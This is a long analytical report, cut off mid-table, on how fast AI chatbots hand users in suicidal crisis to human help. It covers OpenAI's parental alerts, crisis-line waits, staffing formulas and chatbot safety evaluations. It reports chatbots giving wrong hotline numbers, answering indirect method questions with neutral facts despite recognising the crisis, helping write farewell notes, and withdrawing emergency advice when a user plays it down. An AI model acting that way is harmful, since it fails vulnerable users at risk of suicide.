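In September 2025, OpenAI began alerting parents who have linked their accounts with their teenager's. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

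The current rules, in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, also cover disordered eating and accounts that OpenAI deactivates over violence. Parents learn what kind of concern arose but can't read the chat. The teenager can end the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent when this happens.

Those rules describe the alerts as "not real-time monitoring" and give no review time. When the teenage version came out, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review everything the software flags and that OpenAI aims to notify parents "within an hour of the prompt".

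Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff review the case before any alert goes out, and OpenAI says it tries to complete this review in under an hour.

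The two one-hour targets cover different stages. Jonas's parental target starts with the user's message, so it includes the time the software takes to detect the danger. The Trusted Contact target covers the review, and OpenAI doesn't say when that hour starts. If the software missed the first message and flagged a second one 40 minutes later, a 50-minute review could meet the Trusted Contact target but would miss the parental one by half an hour.

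Neither target covers the time until somebody reads the alert, which could be hours if it arrives at night. OpenAI warns users that a contact may not be available right away and that they should not rely on this feature alone. The wording of the alert may also slow the response. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, the contact first reads that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and has to open further details to learn that the user discussed suicide. This protects the user's privacy, but a busy friend might not respond until the evening.

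A one-hour delay might have been short enough for the 23-year-old in Texas, whose last conversation lasted four hours, but it is much too long for someone who needs help through what Whiteside calls "the next 10 minutes".

OpenAI has given both targets without figures for how often it meets them, how long the slowest review took or how many alerts it sends. A company could say that it aims for an hour even if it reviewed half its cases in 20 minutes and the rest the next morning.

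Trusted Contact also helps only people who set it up in advance. Someone who first looks for it during a crisis must find the setting, choose a contact and wait for that person to accept. When NPR looked for the feature, it was hard to find (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, from data OpenAI released in 2025, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

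### Did the parental alerts arrive?

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested the alerts by creating more than a dozen teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Its researchers used them for conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, some lasting up to an hour. None of the new accounts produced an alert, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The researchers received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and concluded that alerts seem to depend on the account's history rather than on how serious the teenager's words are.

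OpenAI disputes this. It told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). OpenAI says alerts can take up to a few hours to start working after two people link their accounts. It also told Engadget that a technical fault may have delayed some messages.

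Both explanations fit the results, because the accounts with a long history had presumably also been linked for longer. A better test would be to link a new account, leave it unused for two days and then start a serious conversation. If the alert arrived, OpenAI's explanation would be the more likely one. If it didn't, the researchers could try an account that was several weeks old but had been used only to discuss homework, to separate the effect of the account's age from that of its history.

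OpenAI's explanation is not very reassuring in any case, because a parent who links the accounts on the evening they become worried may get no alert that night, when they most expect one. The institute says ChatGPT also failed a test based on the parental alert provisions in Adam's Law, which have not yet taken effect.

The institute gets some of its funding from the industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and says its findings are independent. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing how long its alerts take, measured from the user's message.

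### Tumbler Ridge: reviewed but not passed on

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, over descriptions of gun violence, but did not tell the police. She killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then five pupils and a teacher at the town's secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) put the number of injured at about 25.

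In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that reviewers had considered both whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They had found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. But several reviewers had urged the company's leaders to alert local officials, according to Wall Street Journal reporting retold by Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*.

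Most of this handoff worked. The software detected the account, people read the messages in context, and the company stopped the conversation. But the reviewers' decision did not bring in anyone who could visit her or speak to her family. A one-hour limit on the review would have made no difference, because there were eight months to spare.

The word "imminent" was probably the main problem. It makes sense for deciding whether to send officers to somebody's door tonight, but it excludes cases where the police would have months to make enquiries. Nobody can say whether the police would have prevented the shooting, since the messages may not have named a target or a date.

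The ban also gave less protection than it seemed to. OpenAI closed the user's first account without telling anyone, then lost track of her. It has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it learned of her second account only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before staff can refer the case. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult decisions. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

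According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and they pass the more serious cases on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI gives no time limit for any of these stages, so a case could wait a week between them without missing a published target.

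OpenAI's referrals seem to have risen steeply. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Before the shooting, it typically made 15 to 30 a year, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. If the third-quarter rate held for a year, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals, over 25 times the top of the earlier range.

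It is harder to say whether this is an improvement, because OpenAI published no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI also gave no breakdown of what the police found, so the referrals could include many prevented attacks or very few. The company plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027. The most useful figures would be the time from the first flagged message to the referral and the share of referrals that the police considered justified.

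In October 2026, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that repeated cases might lead to a temporary pause of the account. The chat would stop very quickly, but nobody outside the company would necessarily be told. OpenAI is still working on a notice to parents when it pauses a teenager's account. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) warns that suddenly removing a chatbot can itself harm people who are attached to it.

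### Staff who watched the conversations

The researchers who tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, supervised it much more closely. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

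If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Clinicians and researchers also read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, such as when it gave medical advice. Those 28 interventions amount to roughly one for every four of the 106 people, although some people may have needed more than one.

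The staff read messages after Therabot had sent them, so they could correct a bad reply but not prevent it. The counts show how often staff stepped in but not how long after the message, so the trial is better evidence that a chatbot needs supervision than of how quickly staff can step in.

The 13 corrections are the more awkward result for chatbot companies, because OpenAI's alerts start from signs of danger in what a user writes, whereas the Therabot staff also looked for mistakes by the chatbot. A system that detects only distress would miss bad medical advice given to a calm user.

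Having people read every conversation would be difficult at ChatGPT's scale. A million users a week mention suicide or self-harm, which is about 6,000 an hour. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 1,000 reviewers on duty day and night. At 4.2 employees per post, that is about 4,200 people for these users alone. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so its software has to filter out nearly all of these conversations before a person sees them.

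A trial also has advantages over a company. Participants have agreed to let staff read their messages, and the researchers know how to contact them, while a company may have only a user's email address.

### Should a person step in automatically?

False alarms are a serious objection, because very few of the people who mention suicide are in immediate danger. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are in immediate danger. Software that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others would produce about 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be genuine.

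Human review helps a great deal. If staff passed on 95 per cent of the genuine alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, they would send about 855 genuine alerts and 500 false ones. But these assumptions are generous, as Partnership on AI notes that risk assessments are poor at predicting what people will do, and Samaritans cites research in which chatbots handled very low and very high risk better than the levels in between.

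The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. Showing a user a hotline number they don't need briefly irritates them, but an unnecessary call to a parent could start a painful argument or reveal something the teenager wanted to keep private. OpenAI accepts that risk because it considers alerting a parent by mistake better than staying silent.

When OpenAI's staff met to discuss about ten possible referrals to the police, the company's investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, but its lawyers argued for more privacy, Mint reports. The company has also said that officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and their family. In one case, OpenAI did not refer a teenager in Texas who had role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT in detail, and its staff know of no violence by him since. In August 2025, the company said that it did not refer any self-harm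 cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The coalition of suicide prevention experts that Whiteside belongs to also wants companies to avoid "carceral responses", which treat a person in crisis as somebody to be detained.

Loss of trust may be the hardest drawback to measure. Samaritans asked a panel of people with experience of these problems why others confide in chatbots, and they said chatbots are private, always available and less judgmental. Whiteside says that suicidal people share instructions online for setting up a chatbot "therapist" that will never mention professionals. Routine staff review could drive such users away, as AB 1988's moderators might have.

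The case for involving a person is that many users won't contact one themselves. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of AB 1988 describes a 26-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT in August 2025 that all his preparations were complete. Nobody alerted the authorities, and he died. Whiteside, like the drafters of AB 1988, regards such crises as short, so a brief intrusion could save someone who would later be glad of it.

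The strength of both arguments depends on how the company responds. A hotline number should appear immediately, without review, since it does little harm if the software is wrong. A review is worth the wait before alerting a parent, and certainly before sending the police. Trusted Contact avoids some of the objections because the user chose the contact while well and knows in advance what OpenAI may tell that person, but it protects only users who have enrolled.

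A live transfer that the user agrees to might avoid more of them. Whiteside suggests that the chatbot offer to connect someone in an acute crisis to 988, and stay in the conversation to suggest ways to lower stress while the person talks to the counsellor. The company wouldn't need to judge the case first. Transfers would need counsellors free to answer, and Whiteside thinks chatbot companies should help pay for them.

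## Crisis lines and the time callers wait for a person

When a chatbot refers a user to a crisis line, the user still has to wait for a counsellor to answer. If that takes ten minutes, a faster chatbot barely shortens the total wait. In the United States the line is usually the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres. Chatbot companies don't run these centres or decide how many staff they have.

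### From dialling to an answer

A caller to 988 hears a greeting and chooses between a local centre, a Spanish-language service and the Veterans Crisis Line. According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the network sends local calls to a centre near the caller's approximate location. It still routes texts by area code, so a student who has kept a phone number from home may reach counsellors in another state. It routes chats by the zip code the user enters beforehand.

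If no local counsellor answers a call within two minutes, it generally goes to a national backup centre. The limit for texts and chats is five minutes. These limits are a compromise, because local counsellors know more about nearby clinics and mobile crisis teams than backup counsellors do. The Spanish-language service has no backup, since the national centres work only in English. In its worst month, people who texted in Spanish waited more than ten minutes on average.

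The official waiting time for 988 leaves out the greeting and the menu. The clock starts once the person has chosen a service, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988. The average also covers only the contacts that a counsellor answered, so someone who hangs up after waiting four minutes doesn't affect it.

### The target and the results

SAMHSA's *Saving Lives in America* (2024), the federal plan for 988, aims for counsellors to answer more than 90 per cent of calls, texts and chats "in a timely manner". Under a separate goal, local centres were to be answering more than 90 per cent of the texts and chats they received by 29 September 2026, although the network's administrator did not expect every centre to manage it. The New York Times' *The U.S. Has a New Crisis Hotline* reported a stricter aim when 988 launched in 2022, to eventually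 answer 95 per cent of calls within 20 seconds. That target sets both a share of calls and a time limit, but the main measures GAO lists are the number of contacts, the share answered and the average time to answer, none of which shows how many callers waited longer than 20 seconds.

The table uses GAO's figures for July 2022 to September 2025. Abandoned contacts are those that ended before a counsellor answered.

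| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer, best and worst months | 31 s to 39 s | 44 s to over 12 min | 27 s to over 4 min |
| Abandoned | 17% in July 2022, 10% in September 2025 | up to 18% in a month | up to 30% in a month |
| Answered locally in the median state, September 2025 | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 min | 53 min | 30 min |

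Waits for texts and chats are less predictable, partly because each conversation occupies a counsellor for longer than a call does and some states don't staff these services around the clock. Waits also rose in the summer of 2024, when an advertising campaign and technical improvements brought in many more texts and chats. These waits matter for chatbot referrals because someone who is already typing will probably prefer to text or chat with a counsellor.

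The state and territory figures in 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) add up to about 500,000 calls routed to local centres that month. Local counsellors answered 86 per cent of these calls, 9 per cent of callers gave up while waiting for a local centre, and nearly 5 per cent went to the national backup. In Mississippi, counsellors answered 98 per cent of calls, in an average of 1.5 seconds. In Texas they answered 68 per cent, in an average of 49 seconds, and 19 per cent of callers gave up. Waits can therefore differ widely for people who call 988 after a chatbot shows them the number, depending on which state's centres receive the call.

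Contacts with the 988 crisis line were 15 per cent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), and about three in four centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey.

### Four ways to check a crisis line

Published monthly figures are the cheapest check. They make it easy to spot a state that is falling behind, but hard to spot rare failures. Officials told GAO that about one contact in 100,000 had a recorded wait of more than four hours, sometimes because of a fault at a telephone company.

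In silent monitoring, a supervisor listens to a call or reads a chat without taking part, and judges how well the counsellor handled it. GAO has examined the Veterans Crisis Line's use of silent monitoring. A supervisor may notice that a counsellor answered very quickly but assessed the risk carelessly. Task & Purpose's *Veterans Crisis Line workers juggled multiple chats and texts with veterans* describes staff who handled several conversations at once. That shortens the queue, but each veteran may wait longer for every reply, and the time to answer doesn't include this delay. Silent monitoring doesn't cover people who gave up before a counsellor answered.

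A test call can measure the whole wait, including the greeting and the menu, but it takes a counsellor away from real callers. The law behind the federal plan requires criteria for testing the hotline every year, including its backup centres. The 988 system can't separate test contacts from real ones in its data, but officials expect tests to make up at most 1 per cent of the volume, even on days when they change the system.

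Inspectors can read contracts, emails and call records that the public never sees. This access is especially useful for the Veterans Crisis Line because, as KFF notes, the line doesn't publish a monthly breakdown of its calls from 988. Inspectors' reviews also cover what happens after a call is answered. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes* (2026) followed allegations about how the line sends emergency services to veterans, the stage at which somebody physically reaches them.

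### A backup centre that received two calls

*Review of Contracted Backup Services for the Veterans Crisis Line* (2026), an audit by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, found that the department spent about $11.2 million on staff for a backup centre between mid-July 2022 and June 2023. The centre received two calls in that time, both in August 2022, and probably nobody answered either, judging by their length.

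The contract required the centre to answer 10 per cent of 988 calls, to keep its staff in practice, and all calls if the main system failed. A new subcontractor took over on 15 July 2022, the day before 988 launched. It planned to have 50 staff by October and 92 by November, but it reached 50 eight months late and never reached 92.

It also lacked the security approval needed to handle veterans' data. In 2019, officials had filled in a checklist wrongly and concluded that the service didn't need approval, although the contract required the centre to record every call. Crisis line officials knew about the problem within about six weeks of the new subcontract. At a meeting on 2 November 2022, the line's deputy director said the contractor was at least one to two years away from providing the service.

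The payments continued anyway while the contracting officer waited for a decision from the crisis line's managers. The official who approved the invoices relied on the contracting officer's advice. In March 2023 that official rated the contractor's performance as satisfactory, and in April the department extended the contract for another year. The department ended the backup service in June and paid a further $677,575 to settle.

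The 10 per cent rule was a good idea because it continuously tested the backup centre with real calls. If the centre had been ready, it would have answered calls every day. The call data showed that it answered almost none for 11 months, and the managers still didn't act. The main line's answer rate would not have exposed the problem, since an idle backup doesn't affect that rate until the main system fails.

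The finding concerns money and readiness, not veterans left waiting. The department had begun building its own backup system, which was minimally operational by May 2022, so a breakdown would not necessarily have left callers with nobody to talk to. The audit came out more than three years after the service ended, which was too late to fix the backup but could still help the department recover the money.

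### How many counsellors are enough?

Centres can estimate the wait before hiring anyone. Suppose a centre receives 10 handoffs an hour from chatbots, and each takes a counsellor 20 minutes. The workload *a* is 10 × 20/60 = 3.33, so an average of 3.33 counsellors are busy at any time. Three counsellors would fall steadily behind, so the centre needs at least four.

The Erlang C formula, which also produced the waits for AB 1988's moderators, gives the chance that all *N* counsellors are busy when a new request arrives at random. It has two parts:

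A = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!

B = (*a*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*)

chance of waiting = B/(A + B)

With six counsellors, A is 24.64 and B is 4.29, so the chance of waiting is 4.29/28.92, or 14.8 per cent. The average wait for callers who have to wait is 20/(6 − 3.33) = 7.5 minutes. The average for all callers is 14.8 per cent of that, or 67 seconds.

To find the share of callers answered within 20 seconds, the centre must calculate the chance that a caller is still waiting after 20 seconds. This is the chance of waiting at all, multiplied by *e* to the power −(*N* − *a*)*t*/*T*, where *t* is 20 seconds and *T* is the length of a conversation, 1,200 seconds. With six counsellors, the result is 0.148 × 0.957 = 0.142, so they answer about 86 per cent of callers within 20 seconds.

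| Counsellors | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Answered within 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | about 20 min | 35% |
| 5 | 33% | 3 min 55 s | 68% |
| 6 | 15% | 67 s | 86% |
| 7 | 6% | 20 s | 94% |
| 8 | 2% | 6 s | 98% |

To answer 95 per cent of calls within 20 seconds, the centre needs eight counsellors on shift, each of whom would be free for more than half of it. This idle time makes the quick answers possible, though it can look wasteful to whoever pays for it. At 4.2 employees for each post, the centre would need about 34 employees to fill the eight posts.

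Real shifts vary more than the formula assumes. If two of the eight counsellors take a break together, the mean wait rises from 6 seconds to 67. If requests double and stay at that level, it rises to about eight minutes. People in distress may also contact a line at the same time after a shared event, much as the robotaxis all sent requests during San Francisco's power cut.

The formula also assumes everyone waits until they are answered. Chiang, Law and Yip (2024), in *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, studied Open Up, a text-based crisis service for young people in Hong Kong. They estimated that users were willing to wait about four minutes on average. Of the 103,585 people who asked for a chat and accepted the terms over about two years, 42 per cent left before a counsellor took their case.

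An extended formula, Erlang A, accounts for people who give up. With four counsellors and Open Up's average patience, about one person in five would leave the queue. Their leaving would shorten the wait for the others to an average of only 24 seconds, so an understaffed line can still publish an excellent average speed of answer.

Chiang and colleagues found that neither formula suited Open Up, where demand changed by the hour, shifts overlapped and counsellors handled several chats at once. Anxious users also sent repeated requests, which made demand look higher than it was. The researchers instead built a computer simulation of individual users and counsellors. After Open Up used the simulation to assign staff, the share of requests that became conversations rose from 37 to 55 per cent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

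### Answering the most urgent messages first

A crisis line with too few counsellors can still shorten the wait for the people in most danger by answering them first. This is easier with texts than with calls, because staff or software can read the first message when setting the order.

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers handled more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025, originally had counsellors read the queue and pick out the most urgent texters. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* quotes its chief data scientist calling this method "slow". The charity then used a list of 50 words, such as "die" and "suicide", and moved any conversation that contained one to the top of the queue. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list flagged people who wrote that they were *not* suicidal and missed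 people who described an immediate danger without using any of the listed words.

The charity replaced the list with software that learned from past conversations. Counsellors had recorded the level of risk after each one, and the software learned which words and phrases in the opening messages went with high risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, it gave 52 per cent fewer false alarms than the list and missed 13 per cent fewer of the people at imminent risk. The charity also reported 90.2 per cent accuracy, but this figure is less informative because, if one texter in a hundred were at imminent risk, software that flagged nobody would be 99 per cent accurate.

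A later version used neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that it detected 86 per cent of people at severe, imminent risk, and the charity expected to reach 94 per cent of high-risk texters within five minutes. If the second figure covers only the people the software flags, about 81 per cent of those at severe risk would be flagged and answered within five minutes (0.86 × 0.94). The 14 per cent the software misses would join the ordinary queue, and might wait longer than they would have without ranking.

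The charity's best evidence comes from the 48 hours around election night in 2016, when it received four times its usual volume. Crisis Text Line's *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020) gives the average wait for high-risk texters during that period as 39 seconds. These are the charity's own figures, and it didn't publish the wait for other texters alongside them, so they don't show how much of the speed came from ranking texters by risk.

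The arithmetic makes a large effect plausible. In the example with four counsellors, the average wait is 19.7 minutes. If the centre moves the most urgent tenth to the front, their average wait falls to about 3.6 minutes, and the average for the others rises only to 21.5 minutes. Ranking alone doesn't reduce total waiting time, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that other texters waited less too, probably because counsellors no longer had to read through the queue by hand.

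Asking people how much danger they are in is simpler, but some will exaggerate. Open Up tried a chatbot that asked users about their risk, and it rated 30 per cent of them as high risk or in crisis, compared with 1 per cent when counsellors did the screening. Open Up suspended the chatbot in November 2019 after finding in spot checks that some users were overstating their condition to jump the queue. Quebec's Suicide.ca also asks users directly, and gives priority to anyone who says they are planning an attempt within minutes or hours, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*. Exaggerated answers delay help for others, but a line that doubts everyone who reports being in danger could leave a person at real risk waiting.

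Ranking has helped most where waits were longest. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a message-sorting system developed at Stanford cut patients' waits from 10 hours to under 10 minutes. A crisis line that already answers within a minute has much less to gain.

### Does a shorter wait save lives?

The evidence that crisis lines help is better than the evidence about how fast they need to answer. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of telephone lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the calls. These studies could only measure people who got through. An earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, found that most research on longer-term outcomes compared a single group before and after, and that only one study was a randomised trial. People often contact a crisis line at their worst moment, so some would have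 felt better later anyway.

AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes the largest study, which found that 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide in the period after the launch, compared with the 39,901 that researchers had projected from earlier trends. Deaths were 18.2 per cent below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6 per cent below it in states with low uptake.

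The difference between the states is encouraging because it fits the idea that answering more calls saves lives. But deaths also fell well below the projection where uptake was low, so something else may explain much of the drop. An outside expert told Scientific American that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. The study also didn't compare short waits with long ones, and a state could answer many more calls without answering them faster.

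Research on waiting mostly concerns waits for treatment. In *While they wait*, a survey of Australian adolescents with anxiety or depression, those who had waited longer for a first session were somewhat more distressed. The correlation was 0.29, so waiting time accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in distress. The survey was conducted only once, and the most distressed patients may have needed specialists with longer waiting lists. The result is weak evidence about the difference between waiting 20 seconds and two minutes on the phone.

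Waiting clearly leads some callers to hang up. The New York Times reported that 80 per cent of the callers who hung up on the Lifeline in 2021 did so within two minutes of the greeting. About a quarter of those who hung up tried again within a day and got through. Some of the others presumably changed their minds, lost their privacy or had a bad connection, which are among the reasons SAMHSA gives for abandoned contacts. Nobody knows how many came to harm, because the Lifeline had no conversation with them to follow up.

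The two-minute figure casts doubt on when calls move to the backup centres, since most callers who give up have gone by then. Texts may have the same problem. If American texters were as patient as Open Up's users, about 70 per cent of those still without an answer would have left before the five-minute limit. A short-staffed centre could offer contacts to local and backup counsellors at the same time after, say, 30 seconds, and compare how many people it lost with the number lost under the present rule. That trial would show whether faster answers bring more people to a counsellor, but not whether they prevent deaths.

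## Testing a chatbot's handoff from the first warning sign to a human reply

A crisis line starts timing when the caller chooses a service. A chatbot company has no such clear starting point, because the first warning sign may be a passing remark in a long conversation, and the software may not detect it. Researchers have often tested how chatbots respond to users at risk, but most of these tests score the chatbot's replies and don't time the handoff.

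### What the published tests measure

A Polish team sent 29 chatbots a series of increasingly alarming messages. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers based the messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess suicide risk. The first message said the user felt very depressed, and the last said the user was about to act.

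*Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (Scienceline, 2026) reports that researchers rated 15 chatbots as marginal, 14 as inadequate and none as adequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for another country. Even after the researchers entered their location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number. A wrong number could delay a real user by several minutes, but a test that checks only whether the chatbot suggests calling someone would count the reply as a success.

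In a larger test, reported in *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues took 2,046 messages from public collections of mental health conversations, dropped two they could not classify, and sent each of the rest three times to five AI models. An AI judge scored the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26 per cent for gpt-5-nano to 2.79 per cent for grok-4-fast. These overall rates are lower than the rates for people at risk, because about 60 per cent of the messages showed no crisis. When the message was about self-harm, 17.5 per cent of grok-4-fast's replies were harmful.

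The models received each message without any earlier conversation, so the test can't show whether a chatbot would be late to detect a danger. This limitation is common because most studies of this kind send a chatbot one scripted prompt and assess the reply, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*.

Newer tests use simulated users who hold longer conversations with the chatbot. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) created 100 characters for *VERA-MH*, with 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They recommend that an AI play each character in two conversations of up to 30 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. A second AI then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help.

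Belli and colleagues score only the text and deliberately ignore pop-ups, timers and any human escalation outside the conversation. A company could therefore get the top rating with no human reviewers on duty, and would get no credit for having excellent ones.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version of this test. The clinicians faulted the chatbot for failing to notice a risk in only 4 of their 270 ratings, but for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 144. A chatbot that detects risk well may therefore still fail at later steps of the handoff.

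*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested apps as the public uses them, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Three Character.AI characters fully recognised the danger in 62 to 88 per cent of conversations when the simulated user had suicidal thoughts, but in only 17 to 28 per cent when the user had a plan. The researchers caution that the AI judge may have reacted differently to more explicit messages, which could explain part of the drop.

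Their judge scored every reply, but they combined the scores into one result per conversation instead of counting the turns before each chatbot recognised the danger. If all 20 turns contain a risk, a chatbot that recognises 12 of them gets the top result even if they are the last 12, provided that it doesn't wholly miss a message about planning or acting.

*Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* (2023) counts conversation turns. In one of its two simulations, 25 chatbots recommended human help after the fourth prompt on average and ended the conversation only after the ninth. Turn counts are useful for comparing chatbots, but they don't measure delay, because nine messages can take five minutes or a whole evening.

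### The trial that timed a human response

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) comes closest to timing a handoff. It describes a study of Sona, a mental health chatbot backed by a team of clinicians. A clinician tried to contact any participant who reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire. In the second phase, software also scanned the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts.

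| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Mean time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 min | 11.5 min |
| Median time | 5.4 min | 7 min |
| Longest time | 54 min | 58 min |
| People the clinicians reached | 31% | 42% |

These times are short, but they cover only the middle of the handoff. The software scanned each conversation after it had ended, so someone who mentioned suicide five minutes into a 40-minute chat would have waited 35 minutes before timing began. Timing ended when a clinician tried to make contact, whether or not the person answered. The researchers could calculate a time for only 91 of the 284 alerts in July, and most alerts came from the questionnaire.

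The trial's mean response time was under 12 minutes, but first contact with one participant took about a month. This person triggered an alert at the start of the July phase but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. Thirty days later the person triggered another alert, answered a text and described concrete plans for suicide. The clinician arranged for someone to check on them in person. Nobody knows how much danger the participant was in during those 30 days.

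### The sign that the software misses

Software catches explicit statements more reliably than veiled ones. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson describes a test in which a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen". The chatbot treated the message as a philosophical question and gave no crisis information.

*TherapyProbe* (2026) used a program to search for conversations in which a chatbot fails. The three chatbots it tested had all passed direct crisis tests, but all three failed when simulated users revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. When the experiment was repeated on six models, all six had the same weakness.

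A request for help with a task can also hide distress. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide. But most were still too willing to help with requests such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been clear.

Models sometimes seem to detect danger without acting on it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models often answered indirect questions about methods with neutral facts, even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis. This is one reason to run a separate detector alongside the chatbot, as some companies do.

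A chatbot can also detect a danger and then withdraw its warning. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical advice chatbots on WhatsApp, one chatbot correctly told a simulated user to seek emergency care, but withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptom without giving new facts. People often play down suicidal thoughts too, so a handoff should not be cancelled just because the user takes back what they said.

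OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but most tests are short. *DistressBench* (2026) includes 419 multi-turn conversations, 416 of which have exactly three turns. Even a 30-turn test is much shorter than the months of conversation in Adam Raine's case.

If the software never notices a warning sign, the delay has no upper limit, so the case counts as a miss against any target for the share of handoffs completed on time. A company that promises to complete 95 per cent of handoffs within ten minutes will break that promise if its software misses 6 per cent of users at risk, however many reviewers it hires.

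Glasner and colleagues checked Sona's detector on 58 test conversations in which a user was actively suicidal, and it caught them all. But a detector that misses slightly more than 5 per cent of cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 58. A perfect score on a test this size therefore falls just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that detection is good enough for the company in this example.

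### More alarms, longer queues

Making the software more sensitive reduces misses but usually produces more false alarms. Suppose a company's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them are with someone who is actively suicidal. The company has eight reviewers on duty around the clock, and each review takes ten minutes.

Sona's detector wrongly flagged 2 (0.65 per cent) of the 309 test conversations that showed no crisis. Because the test was so small, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.3 per cent. The table shows what this range would mean for the company if the detector caught all 100 users at risk.

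| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine | Reviewers kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|
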